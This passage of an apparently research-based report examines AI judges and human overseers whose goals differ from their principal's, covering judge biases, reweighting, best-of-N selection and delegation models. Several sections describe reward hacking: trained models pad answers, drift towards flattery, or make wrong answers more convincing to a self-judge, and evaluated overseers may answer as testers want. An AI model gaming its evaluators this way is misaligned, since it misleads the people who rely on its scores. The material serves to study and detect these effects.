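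Cao and colleagues tested this on pairs they had not used for fitting. Average agreement with the datasets' reference labels, which record the better answer in each pair, rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset, RM-Bench, inflates the average. In the pairs the researchers used from it, the right answer was always plain and the wrong one elaborately formatted, so a rule against length and formatting was nearly enough to pick the right answer. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

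Reweighting can also make a good judge worse. On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, average agreement fell by 2.35 points, and agreement for Kimi-K3, one of the strongest judges, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A likely reason is that when a model can work out the right answer, its overall verdict reflects information that 87 separate readings can't capture. However, agreement rose by 7.84 points on another dataset with correctness-based labels, so a principal would have to test reweighting on its own material.

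The main alternatives are fine-tuning, which adjusts the model using labelled examples, and a rubric, which lists criteria in the judge's instructions. Cao and colleagues compared all three on four judges. The table gives the percentage agreement with reference labels.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
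| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
| Rubric with six attributes | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
| Reweighting with the same six attributes | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |

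Reweighting did better than fine-tuning when there were few labels. With all 35,156 labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges, probably because it can also change how a judge processes an answer. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains from reweighting levelled off after 128 to 256 labels, which even a small organisation could produce itself.

A rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to weigh them, much as official strategies left Ofwat to balance bills against investment. The rubric moved the weights of three of the judges closer to those fitted to the reference labels. Qwen3.5-4B's agreement rose by three points, but its weights moved slightly further away. A principal who checks only whether a rubric improves agreement may therefore wrongly conclude that the judge now weighs the criteria as the principal does.

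### Limits of the estimated weights

The estimated weights describe how a judge behaves, not how it computes its verdict. The model also adds up each attribute's contribution separately, so it can't capture a preference for one attribute that depends on another. For example, a principal might value detail only when the answer is correct, since a detailed wrong answer can mislead more than a brief one. Attributes such as depth, detail and elaboration tend to occur together, so weight can shift from one to another with little effect on the model's predictions. The combined weight on such a group is usually more trustworthy than the weight on any one attribute in it.

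Part of a judge's verdict may also not depend on the measured attributes. Feuer and colleagues tested how well judges' scores on individual criteria explained their overall scores, using a regression that allowed criteria to interact. The unexplained part was generally much larger than the judges' sensitivity to changes in an answer's formatting. They attributed this mainly to the benchmark's design rather than to particular judges.

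The comparison with the principal is also less reliable if a judge reads correctness badly. Its readings will then predict the principal's choices poorly, and the regression will give correctness a small weight even if the principal cares about little else. The fitted weights are the best way to use that judge's readings, but they can understate how much the principal values correctness.

Most importantly, the reference labels may not reflect the principal's considered view. Cao and colleagues used labels from a mixture of human raters, AI models and benchmark designers. Picking the longer answer matched the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. A judge that prefers long answers would therefore seem to share the principal's values if measured against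 Nectar, but not if measured against PPE Best-of-K. Even human labels may record only the first impression of someone who never checked the answers' facts. A principal who wants to know whether a judge gives the same weight to each quality as it does should label some pairs itself, slowly, and before seeing the judge's verdicts.

### Known biases: errors or different weights?

The biases that researchers have documented most often in AI judges are favouring an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. Some biases are failures to read the answers properly, while others reflect what the judge rewards.

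Position bias is an error, since no principal would give any weight to where an answer appears in a prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, but Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. Earlier studies cited in the paper found rates of 25% to 50% across a range of models, so a principal can't assume that a published figure applies to its own judge.

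The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the results, but this can expose another bias. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on a part of the LLMBar benchmark designed so that the worse answer looks better. Averaging over both orders lowered agreement with human labels from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a similar effect on LLMBar, where swapping positions lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points.

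Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). They concluded that length was now much less of a practical concern, at least with the single set of instructions they used. However, *Judging the Judges* reports that three judges clearly preferred answers expanded with filler, while Claude leaned towards the shorter answer and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, every judge usually chose the longer. Both papers' findings can be right. In ordinary pairs, longer answers also differ from shorter ones in many other ways, and those differences may hide a preference for padding that appears when only the length changes.

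Judges rarely misjudge length. In data from Cao and colleagues, judges who picked different winners still agreed 96.2% of the time on which answer was wordier. If a judge favours long answers and the principal wants short ones, they probably weigh length differently. If the principal wants thorough explanations, the judge's preference may not diverge from the principal's, but it becomes an error when the judge mistakes padding for information. To distinguish this error from a difference in weighting, a researcher can pad an answer and ask the judge whether it has become more informative. If the judge answers no but still prefers the padded version, it is giving weight to length.

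#### Preference for a judge's own answers

Self-preference is the hardest of these biases to measure, because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. Yang and colleagues therefore compared only answers of about equal quality, as scored by two other models. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer from these pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from its choices between other models' answers. Across 20 models, more capable models did not reliably show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. The method depends on the pairs being equal in quality. The researchers treated scores within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale as equal, but the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Averaging their scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Human experts agreed with the method's sorting of pairs into equal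 and unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A model that makes a mistake in an answer is likely to find the same mistake convincing when it judges that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this from self-preference by comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model. Only the excess counts as self-preference, and the rest is inaccuracy.

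Researchers disagree about whether self-preference survives when the judge isn't told who wrote what. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections instead of writing text, which removed differences in style. Self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation, leaving a small effect in the opposite direction. But judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whoever had made them. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers written medical answers, reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even without names. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did.

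Style could explain both results. Training may give a model a particular style, which it then uses when writing and rewards when judging. This preference would appear with written answers and vanish when there is no style to recognise. Hiding the author's name would not remove it, because the difference would be in the weight the judge gives to style. A label, by contrast, adds no information about the quality of an answer the judge can already see. Removing the label solves the problem whether the judge gives weight to authorship or wrongly infers quality from it.

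Better instructions only partly reduce a judge's self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites evidence that self-preference persists even with fully objective rubrics, and concludes that rubric design does not control it effectively. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers one dimension at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A principal comparing several models would do better to choose a judge from a different model family from any of them.

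### Why a consistent judge can be consistently wrong

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same case, and valid if its verdicts measure what the principal wants to know. Suppose the judge from the two-attribute case always returns the verdict it finds likelier. When one answer is correct and the other is more detailed, it always picks the detailed one, while the principal would pick the correct one. If one answer is better on both attributes in 80 of 100 pairs, the judge agrees with the principal on those 80 and disagrees on the other 20. It is perfectly reliable and has an agreement rate of 80%, but it is wrong about every pair that requires a trade-off.

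The same thing happens with real judges that have cruder faults. Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992, of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for reliability, and it also had the worst position bias. A judge that always favours the same position will repeat its verdicts perfectly.

High agreement with people can also mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend Cohen's kappa, which equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. They found that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of this gap, since with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include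 them, so many of the disagreements are probably about whether two answers are equally good.

Judges who agree with each other may still disagree with the principal. Cao and colleagues found that when two judges both contradicted the reference label, the judges still agreed with each other on 90.9% of attribute readings. Adding more judges with similar weights would make the panel's verdict look more certain without bringing it closer to what the principal wants.

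Mukherjee and Sitaram offer evidence that a judge may have the relevant information even when its verdict is wrong. The 50 judges that agreed with people only 45.6% of the time on misleading pairs had a median agreement of 89% on easy ones. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the human labels on the misleading pairs, and it was right 84.6% of the time. Much of this accuracy could have come from length, because always picking the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels. This fits the idea that surface features carry too much weight in the verdict, although the researchers stress that they have not shown whether the judges used the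 information the probe found.

Before anyone deploys a judge, Norman and colleagues recommend swapping the answers' positions, repeating each test at least three times, correcting for chance, and using at least two kinds of benchmark. A judge's rank can depend heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but close to the bottom on JudgeBench. These checks should catch a judge that is unstable or swayed by position, but they will miss one that puts detail above correctness if the people who labelled the benchmarks did the same. To detect that, the principal has to compare the judge's verdicts with its own considered choices on pairs where the more detailed answer is the less correct one.

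## How a difference in goals shows up in the oversight itself

An overseer who cares little about the principal's goals may check less thoroughly. Even a hard-working overseer may lead the overseen party to serve the overseer's goals instead of the principal's. (An overseer may also report something it knows to be false, which comes up later with auditors' pay.)

### The overseer works less hard

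Checking takes effort, and a principal often can't see how much effort an overseer has made. An official on a fixed salary may still work hard if she believes in what the work achieves. Suppose she gains w in satisfaction from each unit of effort, where w is the weight she gives to a programme's success, and loses e²/2 in satisfaction from making an effort of e. She does best by choosing e = w. If a new government changes the programme's purpose and her w falls from 1 to 0.8, she makes 20% less effort, although her skill and salary are the same.

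Different goals don't always reduce effort. An overseer with strong views may investigate harder to prove its case, as a later section explains.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, tested how political differences affect US federal procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and monitor the suppliers' work. These officers are career civil servants who mostly stay when the presidency changes hands, while political appointees mostly leave. About 80% of appointees were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and about 30% were under Presidents Bush and Trump. A change of party in the White House therefore gives many officers a new principal whose politics they don't share, and others one whose politics they do.

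The researchers matched personnel files to voter registration records and to 1,079,923 contracts that 15,187 officers handled from 2004 to 2019. They left out the Department of Defense, whose personnel records are redacted. They compared each officer's contracts under a president of her own party with her contracts under a president of the other party, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent between officers. They also adjusted for the month of each contract, so an event that affected all officers equally could not produce the result.

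On average, contracts exceeded their planned cost by 18.6% of their initial value. When an officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was higher by about 1% of initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The result held among officers in the same department and year, and it was about the same size around the Bush–Obama and Obama–Trump transitions. Officers from both parties had smaller overruns under their own president, so the result can't simply be due to one party's supporters being thriftier.

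The difference was concentrated in larger contracts, where an officer's effort probably matters most. It was 1.8 percentage points for contracts of at least $25,000, and small and statistically insignificant for those below that. Political mismatch had no clear effect on delays across all contracts. But among contracts expected to last at least 148 days, delays were shorter when the president belonged to the officer's own party. The reduction was 1.7% of the planned duration, or 4.3% of the average delay.

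#### Is it morale?

Spenkuch and colleagues considered three explanations: managers might give mismatched officers harder contracts, good work might do less for these officers' careers, or the officers might care less about the job. The researchers found little support for the first. Officers handled about the same number of contracts whichever party held the White House, and the contracts were similar in size, length and predicted overrun. Mismatched officers' contracts could still have been harder in some unrecorded way, but that difference would have to be unrelated to all of these characteristics.

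Career incentives do not seem to explain the result either. Officers with larger overruns were no less likely to be promoted, and this remained true when the presidency changed parties. Pay across the civil service also hardly varied with political alignment.

The direct evidence for lower morale is weaker than the evidence against the other two explanations. It comes from 5.6 million responses to a government survey of federal employees, which does not record their names or party. The researchers used sex, minority status and department to estimate how likely each respondent was to be a Democrat. Under Democratic presidents, respondents who were more likely to be Democrats said they were more willing to make an effort and identified more with their organisation's mission. But the survey covers civil servants in general, not just procurement officers, and people who dislike a president may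 describe their work more negatively even if they do it just as well as before.

Morale may also depend on how superiors treat their staff. The same respondents reported more trust and more useful feedback when their party was in power, although these differences were smaller. Low morale is therefore the most plausible of the three explanations, but it is unclear how much of it comes from officers' own convictions.

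Party registration also doesn't show how far goals diverge, so the study estimates only the average effect of belonging to another party. In 15 states the researchers had to rely on a data company's guesses about party, though excluding those states made little difference. If some party labels are wrong, the true effect of a mismatch is probably somewhat larger than the estimate.

#### What a principal would notice

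On larger and longer contracts, costs and delays both got worse under mismatched officers, which suggests that these officers put in less effort. If they had worked just as hard but cared more about speed and less about cost, their contracts would have finished sooner. An improvement on one goal at the expense of another suggests that overseers weigh the goals differently.

A principal should also look at complex cases, since an overseer can neglect these while routine work looks normal. Timing helps too, since overruns in the procurement data diverged only after a change of president. But a principal could hardly detect this in one officer's record. The estimated difference is about $1,800 on a $100,000 contract, while the average overrun for contracts of at least $25,000 is 28.2%, or $28,200 on a contract of that size. It took hundreds of thousands of contracts to separate the effect from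 ordinary variation.

### The overseen party serves the overseer's weights

An overseer who works as hard as ever can still damage the principal's interests, because the overseen party has reason to do whatever the overseer rewards. Suppose a regulator rewards a water company for keeping bills low and for maintaining its pipes. The company puts effort a₁ into the first and a₂ into the second, at a total cost of half the sum of their squares. The regulator rewards each unit of effort according to its own weights, v₁ and v₂, so the company chooses its efforts to maximise:

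v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ − ½(a₁² + a₂²).

One more unit of a₁ brings in v₁ and costs about a₁, so the company stops when a₁ = v₁. Likewise, a₂ = v₂, so the company's efforts match the regulator's weights.

The government weighs the two goals w₁ and w₂. It also counts the cost of the company's effort, since customers eventually pay it. Its net benefit is:

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ − ½(v₁² + v₂²).

This is greatest when the regulator's weights equal the government's, and it is then ½(w₁² + w₂²). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the government's loss from any other regulator:

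½[(w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)²].

The loss is therefore half the squared distance between the two sets of weights. If the government's weights are (1, 1) and the regulator's are (1.5, 0.5), the government gets 0.75 instead of 1. The company's total effort is the same, 2, so the loss comes entirely from how it divides that effort. If the regulator's weights are (1.25, 0.75), half as far from the government's, the loss is a quarter as large, 0.0625. If they are (2, 0), the government gets nothing, the same as if the company had done no work.

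When an overseer chose between fixed options, only the ratios between its weights mattered. Here their size matters too, because the company compares its reward with the cost of effort. A regulator with weights of (0.5, 0.5) gives the two goals the same relative weight as the government does, but it rewards both too little, so the government again gets 0.75.

The damage can be worse when the two tasks compete for the same engineers. Suppose that doing both adds ½a₁a₂ to the company's costs. A regulator with weights (1.5, 0.5) then leads the company to put 1.5 into low bills and nothing into pipes. The government gets 0.375, compared with 0.667 under a regulator who shared its weights.

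This calculation is similar to, but simpler than, the multitask model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their idea to AI systems and credits them with the basic result that agents shift effort towards measurable tasks.

The problem won't show up in the regulator's own reports. In the version without competing tasks, the regulator at (1.5, 0.5) scores the company's work at 2.5 by its own weights, but would have scored the balanced work the government wanted at only 2. The regulator sees a 25% improvement, while the government is 25% worse off. A principal therefore has reason to worry when the overseer's scores improve but the principal's separate measure of the results does not.

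### Choosing and training AI systems by a judge's scores

AI developers often use a judge's scores to choose among answers. In best-of-N selection, a system produces several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The judge's mistakes and the way it weighs different qualities therefore affect which answers people receive, even though the judge doesn't change how the system writes.

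Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which developers might well consider good enough. But choosing the answer that GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt captured only 21.0% of the improvement in reference score that perfect selection would have brought over choosing at random.

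Suppose four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random yields 0.74 on average, and choosing perfectly yields 0.90. A judge that captures 21% of that difference yields about 0.78 on average.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. GPT-5 often correctly scored all four answers to one prompt above all four answers to another, but this doesn't help in choosing among the four. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating answers of similar quality. A principal should therefore test a judge on the kinds of close choices it will have to make.

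This is good evidence that a respectable-looking judge can choose badly, but not that it has the wrong weights. On 7,000 pairs of answers, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two directly instead of scoring each one separately. GPT-5 then captured 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%, mostly because ties nearly disappeared. Much of the loss on these pairs therefore came from scoring the answers separately. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget. The reference scores are also only a stand-in for what users want.

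*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges of AI research agents. The judges were less accurate at picking out a verified piece of work when it was grouped with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra alternative is another chance to make a mistake.

#### Training against a judge

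Training on a judge's scores changes the system itself, whereas selection only chooses among answers the system already produces, so training more closely resembles the water company. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model with five different judges, all using the same written criteria. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. On difficult science questions with known answers, they scored between 34.5% and 40.6%.

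Training also made the answers longer. On a sample of 1,000 health questions, the model's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training, 3,016 after training with one judge and 4,742 after training with another. When the researchers penalised length during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average fell from 3,869 to 1,815 and the health score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that rise may reflect a length limit in the test, which had cut off many of the longer answers. Still, without the penalty, the model had learned to write answers twice as long with no gain in its score.

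Only the judge changed, so these differences come from the judges, not the criteria. The judges may differ in how they weigh the criteria, how accurately they apply them, or both. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five judges, also graded the health answers, so that result doesn't show what patients or doctors would prefer. The science questions avoid this problem because they have known answers.

A developer who has fitted a judge's weights, as Cao and colleagues did, can predict which qualities training will exaggerate. But correcting one weight may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that once long answers no longer earn a high score, a system may turn to other features that the scoring model overvalues, most likely flattery and a confident tone.

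In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model, a model that scores answers during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) describes this over-optimisation as well documented and adds that combining several reward models reduces it without eliminating it.

### When the overseer cannot see all the work

When a task is neglected, the overseer may still value it highly but be unable to see whether anyone has done it. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that writes regulations and an overseer, such as a court, that can only approve or veto them. The overseer can see some of the agency's effort, such as its written responses to objections, but not the rest, such as the care behind its scientific analysis.

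Both sides agree on how much each kind of effort improves a regulation. They disagree only about how good a regulation must be before it is better than having none. The model works as follows:

1. The agency decides whether to propose a regulation and how much visible and hidden effort to make.
2. The court sees the visible effort and works out how much hidden effort the agency would have chosen alongside it.
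3. The court approves the regulation if the quality it expects is at least as good as the status quo.

If the court's standard is higher than the agency would have met on its own, the agency has to make more visible effort. This leaves it with less time and money, so it reduces its hidden effort. Dividing the same total effort better would produce a better regulation, which both sides would prefer.

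To see the size of the effect, suppose that quality is four times the sum of the square roots of the two efforts, and that the agency's cost is half the square of its total effort. Suppose also that the court will approve a regulation only if its quality is at least 8.66.

| What the overseer can see | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Agency's benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
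| No overseer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| One kind of effort | 1.86 | 0.64 | 8.66 | 5.53 |
| Both kinds of effort | 1.17 | 1.17 (no longer hidden) | 8.66 | 5.92 |

With partial oversight, the agency makes a total effort of 2.50. The same effort would raise quality to 8.94 if it were divided equally. The distortion looks just like one caused by a court that cares too much about paperwork, even though this court does not.

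Oversight still improves the regulation in this example, because the agency works harder overall. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that oversight always improves the regulation in their model when the agency responds to a demanding overseer by making more visible effort. Distorted effort therefore doesn't show that the principal would do better without the overseer. But sometimes the extra effort isn't worth it to the agency and it abandons the regulation, even though both sides would have preferred the regulation to the status quo if the effort had been better divided.

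### Telling the causes apart

The most useful test for a difference in goals is to make the hidden work visible. An overseer that wanted this work all along should start rewarding it, and the overseen party should then do more of it. If the overseer gives the work little weight, seeing more of it will change little. For example, a water regulator that puts a weight of 1.5 on low bills and 0.5 on sound pipes would still reward low bills three times as much, even if it could inspect every pipe.

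The overseen party's attitude to disclosure is another clue. In the veto model, the agency is sometimes better off and never worse off when the court can see everything, and in the example it gains 0.39. An agency that keeps asking the court to look at its scientific work may well be facing an overseer with poor information. Silence is harder to interpret, because disclosure may be expensive. The result holds only if the agency cares about quality and the court can't hold out for more than its minimum standard. A firm that cares only about profit may prefer to keep its work hidden whatever the overseer's weights are.

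A principal can also give the overseer test cases in which all the relevant facts are plain. For example, the government could ask the water regulator to choose between two imaginary companies, one with lower bills and the other with sounder pipes. If the regulator makes the choice the government would make, but real companies still neglect their pipes, it probably can't see the state of the pipes well enough. If it prefers the company with lower bills when the government would choose the other, it gives low bills more weight than the government does. However, an overseer that knows it is being tested may give the answer the principal wants.

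Replacing the overseer while keeping the information the same is a less decisive test. If the overseen party's behaviour changes, missing information can't be the whole explanation. But the new overseer may differ from the old one in accuracy as well as in weights, as the five judges in the training experiment illustrate.

Zhou's experiment shows how easily an overseer's inaccuracy can be mistaken for a difference in goals. A small model answered grade-school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained on those judgments. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. A regulator whose weights were wrong would produce the same pattern, with the overseer's scores improving but not the principal's results.

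The judge's only task was to decide whether an answer was correct, so it had no competing goals to weigh. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. In one test, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when Zhou told it to redo the calculation. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2%. This change helped the judge assess the facts without changing its goals, so it would not have worked so well if the goals had been the problem.

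The causes can also occur together. An overseer who has lost interest in the principal's goals may stop making difficult inspections and so see less of the overseen party's work. To estimate how much each cause contributes, a principal could pay for full inspections of a random sample of firms, announce them in advance and give the overseer the results. The improvement in the neglected work at those firms, compared with the rest, would indicate how much of the problem came from missing information. Any remaining neglect could reflect the overseer's weights, but the principal would still have to check that the overseer had read the results correctly.

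## Deciding whether to delegate and how much authority to give

An overseer that weighs goals differently from the principal can still be much better than no overseer. To decide whether to appoint one, the principal has to compare the overseer's likely decisions with the ones the principal would make alone with less information. It then has to choose how much authority to give. It can ask only for advice, delegate within limits, keep a right to overrule, or appoint a second overseer.

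### When an imperfect board is worth having

Take the safety board again, with a principal who weighs the two errors 4 to 1 and so has a threshold of 0.8. Suppose that products' probabilities of being safe are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Approving a product costs 4(1 − p) on average and blocking it costs p, so the worse decision costs the principal an extra 5 × |p − 0.8|. A board with threshold t makes the worse decision on every product between t and 0.8. Adding up the extra cost over that range gives an average of

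2.5(t − 0.8)² per product.

A principal who can't read the files has to treat all products alike. Blocking everything is the same as a threshold of 1 and gives a loss of 0.1, while approving everything gives a loss of 1.6. Delegating to the board is therefore better only if the board's loss is below 0.1, which is true for any threshold between 0.6 and 1.

A board that weighs the errors 9 to 1 has a threshold of 0.9 and produces a loss of 0.025, a quarter of the loss from a ban. A board that weighs them equally produces a loss of 0.225, more than twice that of a ban. Here it is safer for the board to be too strict than too lenient, because a strict board approves only products that the principal would also have approved and so can't do worse than a ban. If running the board adds another 0.05 to the loss per product, the range of acceptable thresholds narrows to between about 0.66 and 0.94.

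The principal could also keep the final decision and ask the board only for a recommendation. If the board recommends every product above 0.7, the recommended products are 85% likely to be safe on average, so the principal should follow the advice. With a threshold of 0.5, the average is only 75%, and the principal should ignore the advice and block everything. The advice is worth following when the board's threshold t is at least 0.6, which is also when delegating is better than a ban.

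Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) prove a more general version of this result in *Accept or Reject*. In their model, an agent who leans towards acceptance sees imperfect evidence about whether a project is good. When the principal has no evidence of its own, asking for advice leads to the same decisions as delegating if the advice has any influence, and is better than delegating if it has none. For yes-or-no decisions, then, a principal who keeps the final say loses only the time it takes to read the recommendations.

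### Advice, delegation and caps in graded decisions

Many overseers decide how much of something to require. Suppose a ministry wants a water company to spend the right amount on its pipes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the regulator knows the right amount, and the ministry considers every value equally likely. The regulator always wants the company to spend 0.1 more than the right amount, and this gap is the regulator's bias, b. The ministry's loss is the square of the difference between the amount the company is required to spend and the right amount.

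If the ministry decides alone, its best choice is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates fully, the regulator always overshoots by 0.1, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.01.

Asking for advice turns out to be worse than delegating. If the ministry believed whatever it heard, a regulator that knew the right amount was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the ministry then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the regulator would add 0.2, and so on, until precise reports meant nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser in this position reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there can be at most two ranges, "low" and "high". Call the boundary between them c. After hearing "low", the ministry sets the middle of that range, c/2, and after hearing "high" it sets (1 + c)/2. At the boundary the regulator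 must be indifferent between the two, so the amount it wants, c + 0.1, lies halfway between them:

c + 0.1 = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 0.3.

The ministry therefore sets either 0.15 or 0.65, and its average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. These amounts are right on average but respond only crudely to the condition of the pipes. Under delegation, the amounts are always slightly too high but follow the condition of the pipes exactly, and when the bias is small, that precision matters more than the excess. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

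A cap improves on full delegation. If the ministry lets the regulator choose any amount up to 0.9, the cap binds whenever the right amount is above 0.8. The right amount averages 0.9 in those cases, so the regulator no longer overspends on average when the cap binds. The loss is 0.8 × 0.01 for the cases below 0.8 plus 0.0007 for those above, or 0.0087 in total. A lower cap would do worse because it would be below the average right amount in the cases where it binds. A cap of 0.7, for example, binds when the right amount is between 0.6 and 1, and the average right amount in that range is 0.8. The ministry doesn't need a floor, because the regulator never wants to spend too little.

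This rule comes from Bengt Holmström's model of delegation. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates the result, giving the best cap as 1 − b and the loss as b² − (4/3)b³. It also reports that later work proved no other arrangement does better in this setting unless the principal can use payments. The table applies the same calculations to other biases.

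| Regulator's bias | Ministry decides alone | Advice | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The cap hardly matters when the bias is small, but at a bias of 0.3, delegation is worthwhile with the cap and worse than guessing without it. Advice becomes useless once the bias reaches 0.25. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which is what the ministry would have chosen alone, so the regulator has no real discretion.

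The ministry's ignorance matters as much as the regulator's bias. If the right amount could lie anywhere in a range twice as wide, the ministry's loss from deciding alone would quadruple to 0.33, but its loss from capped delegation to a regulator with a bias of 0.1 would still be under 0.01.

Delegation works in this example only if the ministry leaves the regulator's decisions alone. When the regulator sets 0.6, the ministry can work out that the right amount was 0.5 and will want to correct it. A regulator that expects corrections will inflate its figures, and the ministry will be back to receiving vague advice. (This is a commitment problem, which the next section covers.)

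#### When the principal can't say which cases are likely

Setting the cap requires some idea of how often each case will arise. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a principal who has no such idea and wants to minimize its worst-case loss. Among fixed rules, full delegation is best if the bias is at most 0.5, and no delegation is best above that. Compromises don't help, because any rule that lets decisions respond to the agent's knowledge exposes the principal to the whole bias in some case. But a cap of 0.9 does no harm by this standard when the bias is 0.1, since the largest possible loss is still 0.01.

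Setting the limits at random can lower the principal's worst average loss. With a bias of 0.5, for example, the principal could fix the decision at 0.25 with probability one-third, and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The first set of limits works well in low cases and the second in high ones, so the worst average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The best random rule in the paper lowers it to 0.17. There is almost nothing to gain when the bias is small. With a bias of 0.1, the best random rule reduces the worst average loss by only about 0.01%. A public body would also struggle to explain why it had set a regulator's powers at random.

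### The ally principle and its exceptions

According to the ally principle, a principal does best to delegate to whoever shares its goals most closely. The principle holds in both examples above. The board's loss rises with the distance between its threshold and 0.8, and the ministry's loss from a regulator rises with the regulator's bias. Anesi and Seidmann separate this claim about appointments from the claim that a principal should give a closer ally more discretion. Holmström's model supports both claims. A regulator with a bias of 0.1 gets a cap of 0.9, and one with a bias of 0.2 gets a cap of 0.8.

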